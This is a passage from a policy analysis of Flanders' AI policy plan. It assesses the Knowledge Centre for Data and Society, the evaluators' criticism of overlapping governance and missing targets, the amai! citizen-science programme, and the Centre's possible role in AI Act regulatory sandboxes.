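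The evaluators blamed the design of the plan more than the people running it. Each pillar had its own organisations, funding arrangements and goals, and too little attention went to how one pillar could help another, both in the plan and in its execution. A research team could build a decision-support system for hospitals, and a company could get a subsidy to adopt something similar, without either speaking to the Centre. The evaluators' wording is cautious, and a review of this kind can easily miss informal contacts, but their finding is what one would expect from the way Muyters divided the work.

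The separation also produced extra meetings for largely the same parties, who sat on the steering groups of the Centre, VAIA and the whole plan. A separate group for the Centre is a weak safeguard for its independence if its members mostly represent the same organisations. Van der Graaf and colleagues found no sign that the governance was ineffective, but they called the overlap inefficient. The main steering group formally had a coordinating role but in practice was more of a sounding board, and some of its members were often absent.

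The evaluators considered the pillars logical and complementary and did not recommend abolishing them. They wanted the organisations to revise the plan together so that the pillars would interact more, and eventually to simplify the governance, especially the overlapping steering groups in supporting policy. They also proposed a shared identity and a single desk where companies, public authorities, civil society organisations and citizens could bring a question and be referred to the right party. Such a desk could be useful to the Centre because, if the staff raised the subject, a company asking about a subsidy could hear about the risk of discrimination before it bought anything.

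Meanwhile, the research programme's plan for 2024–2028 added "Responsible AI" as a theme across all its research, which van der Graaf and colleagues saw as a response to public concerns. This partly corrects the 2019 separation of ethics from research, but it leaves researchers to judge the systems they build, so an outside adviser would still be useful. It is unclear whether the Centre is involved in the theme.

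### Advice in practice

The case for a purely advisory centre is that it is cheap, can start quickly and may hear about problems that companies would hide from an inspector. Two early activities illustrate how the Centre used this role.

In February 2020 the European Commission published a white paper on AI, an early step towards the AI Act. On 4 June the Centre consulted a panel of experts from Flanders about it. The Centre summarised the results in AIhub's *European Commission AI white paper* (2020), but did not name the experts there or say how many took part.

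The panel's main complaint was that the Commission had set out more and clearer actions for its "ecosystem of excellence", meaning strong research and industry, than for its "ecosystem of trust". It asked for a roadmap that was just as concrete about ethics, social welfare and law. It also wanted the Commission to use the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals to guide its choice of innovations, instead of adding them later as a requirement. Van Est made a similar objection to the Flemish approach, arguing that values should come first and technology second.

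The panel objected that the Commission's approach would protect privacy and personal data against AI more than it would protect other rights. It wanted specific requirements for every use of AI with a relevant impact on equality or fundamental rights. Better data protection might not have fixed Amazon's recruitment tool, for example. The panel also said that supervisors needed the skills to check AI systems, and that the public needed to know its rights and how to enforce them. Other remarks concerned retraining for employees, the absence of military AI from the white paper, the pandemic, and undefined terms such as "human dignity". Some participants thought the Commission's definition of AI was too broad.

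This is substantial criticism, and the Centre published it within a year of opening. It is less clear that the criticism had any effect. Verschaeren and colleagues write that the draft AI Act treats systems that may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights as high-risk, and one of their examples is recruitment software that discriminates. That is the direction the panel wanted. But the Commission's consultation was open to everyone, so there is no good way to tell how much the Flemish contribution mattered. Criticising the Flemish minister who funds the Centre would also have tested its independence more than criticising the Commission, which doesn't fund it.

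The Centre started the other activity, "amai!", in 2020 with Scivil, the Flemish knowledge centre for citizen science (research in which members of the public take part). The programme brings citizens together with AI specialists and experts on climate and the environment, mobility, health and work. According to Departement EWI, the organisers consulted citizens and civil society at length in 2021 to select four AI projects to carry out in 2022, with up to 75,000 euros each. Van der Graaf and colleagues later noted that the programme was gaining international recognition.

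"Amai!" went further than Muyters's own measures for the public, which mostly provided information, by letting citizens influence which systems would be built. That influence covered at most 300,000 euros' worth of projects in the first round and did not extend to systems that others had already chosen, such as the employment service's models.

### What companies did not know

The government also commissioned a survey of companies, the AI barometer. Its first edition, in 2021, seems to support the decision to fund legal and ethical advice. A quarter of Flemish companies used AI, which put Flanders among the leaders in Europe. Lack of knowledge was the main reason others did not, and Departement EWI reports that companies lacked legal and ethical knowledge as well as technical knowledge. Some companies also saw little use for AI.

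Muyters assumed in 2019 that companies would need this kind of help, and the barometer is the first real evidence that he was right. It does not show that the Centre was the best organisation to provide that help, since a law firm, a business federation or VLAIO might have done so too. It also does not show that the Centre was failing, although the Centre had been open for more than a year by then. This was a baseline measurement with no earlier figure for comparison, and a small team could hardly have reached most companies in that time.

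The barometer also measures only companies' needs. It counts ignorance of the law as an obstacle to using AI, and cannot measure the needs of job applicants or patients who want to know whether a company may use AI on them.

### Goals without targets

Broad goals were defensible in 2019 because nobody knew which uses of AI would matter five years later, and good advice is hard to measure. A target for the number of guidelines would probably have led the centre to write more guidelines, whether or not anyone needed them.

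Van der Graaf and colleagues nevertheless considered the lack of targets a serious weakness. The plan's overall goal was to "give an impulse" to digitalisation and the adoption of AI in business, and they pointed out that giving an impulse is not really a result. Goals this general are fairly easy to reach. The plan as a whole had no concrete objectives with indicators and target values, which made it harder to monitor the plan and steer its pillars towards a common goal.

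The gap was even wider for supporting policy. The government had announced in its budget notes for 2021 that it would develop indicators for the plan. A year later, Departement EWI described the three pillars and listed indicators for research and for business, where VLAIO counts the companies it reaches and the projects it supports, but none for supporting policy. Muyters had set one clear numerical target for this pillar, 100,000 people for the online course, but van der Graaf and colleagues do not report in their summary how many people the course reached.

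They recommended specific, measurable objectives for each pillar and one or two impact indicators for the whole plan. They wanted few indicators, to limit the paperwork, and preferably ones that used existing data. Their example, if adoption remained the goal, was the percentage of companies that use at least one AI technology, as measured by the barometer. All the pillars would have to contribute to it.

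That example would suit the Centre badly, because the adoption figure may fall when the Centre does its job, for instance by persuading an employer to drop a biased recruitment program. It would make more sense to count the organisations that changed or abandoned a system after taking advice, or to check how often ministers respond to the Centre's recommendations. Such figures would take some effort to collect, and organisations might be reluctant to admit they had needed to change anything, but they would at least measure whether the advice influences decisions.

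A 2019 target for public familiarity with AI might have looked like a great success by 2025, mostly because of American chatbots. By then, 64 per cent of people in Flanders had used or tried generative AI, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, according to an imec survey cited in *Economische groei en een toekomstbestendige arbeidsmarkt met artificiële intelligentie* (De Roo, Van Rompuy and colleagues, 2026). It would have been more informative to ask whether people know what they can do when a system treats them unfairly.

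### The renewed plan and the AI Act

The Flemish government continued the plan for 2024–2028, as the evaluators had advised. The structure seems to have survived, since *Flemish Policy Plan AI* still listed three pillars in July 2025. It is unclear whether supporting policy now has measurable targets, and the most recent public figure for the Centre's funding seems to be from October 2023.

The Centre's mandate may be getting firmer. De Roo and colleagues, five members of the Flemish Parliament, wrote in April 2026 that its role was being "further anchored" so that it could advise systematically on the ethical and social implications of AI. They linked this to digital sovereignty, meaning less dependence on non-European technology companies. Systematic advice would be better than advice given only on request. But they did not say whether the anchoring meant a decree, a longer agreement or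 more money, and they mentioned no new powers and no duty for ministers to respond.

Political interest has also shifted. According to De Roo and colleagues, a 2022 parliamentary resolution concentrated on fundamental rights and human control, a 2024 policy note on growth and productivity, and their own note on labour-market disruption. The principles in the 2022 resolution now guide an AI expertise centre at Digitaal Vlaanderen, the Flemish government's digitalisation agency. Public authorities therefore have their own adviser on trustworthy AI, which is closer to their systems than a university centre can be but less independent of the authorities.

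The AI Act created a possible new role for the Centre in regulatory sandboxes. In a sandbox, a company develops or tests a new system in a controlled setting with guidance from supervisors, who sometimes relax certain rules. Verschaeren and colleagues explained in 2023 that Flanders cannot run one on its own under the Act, because the supervisors who must take part are federal. They suggested a national body with a limited service, which could refer companies to Flemish projects for more extensive testing. They also advised involving the Centre closely because of its legal expertise and work on responsible AI.

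This would suit an advisory centre well. The Centre could examine a system before it reached the market, as ethics by design requires, while a supervisor with legal powers took part. The Centre would not need powers of its own, and companies would have more reason to take its advice seriously.

Every member state had to have at least one sandbox running by 2 August 2026, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *AI regulatory sandboxes*, published in April 2026. That same month, De Roo and colleagues were still urging the Flemish government to set up one or more as soon as possible. They added that Flanders had no zones with relaxed rules, although its existing law allowed them. They also proposed a central expertise centre for test environments within VLAIO, the business agency, but did not mention the Knowledge Centre in that connection. It is unclear whether the Knowledge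 Centre has since obtained a place in a Belgian sandbox.
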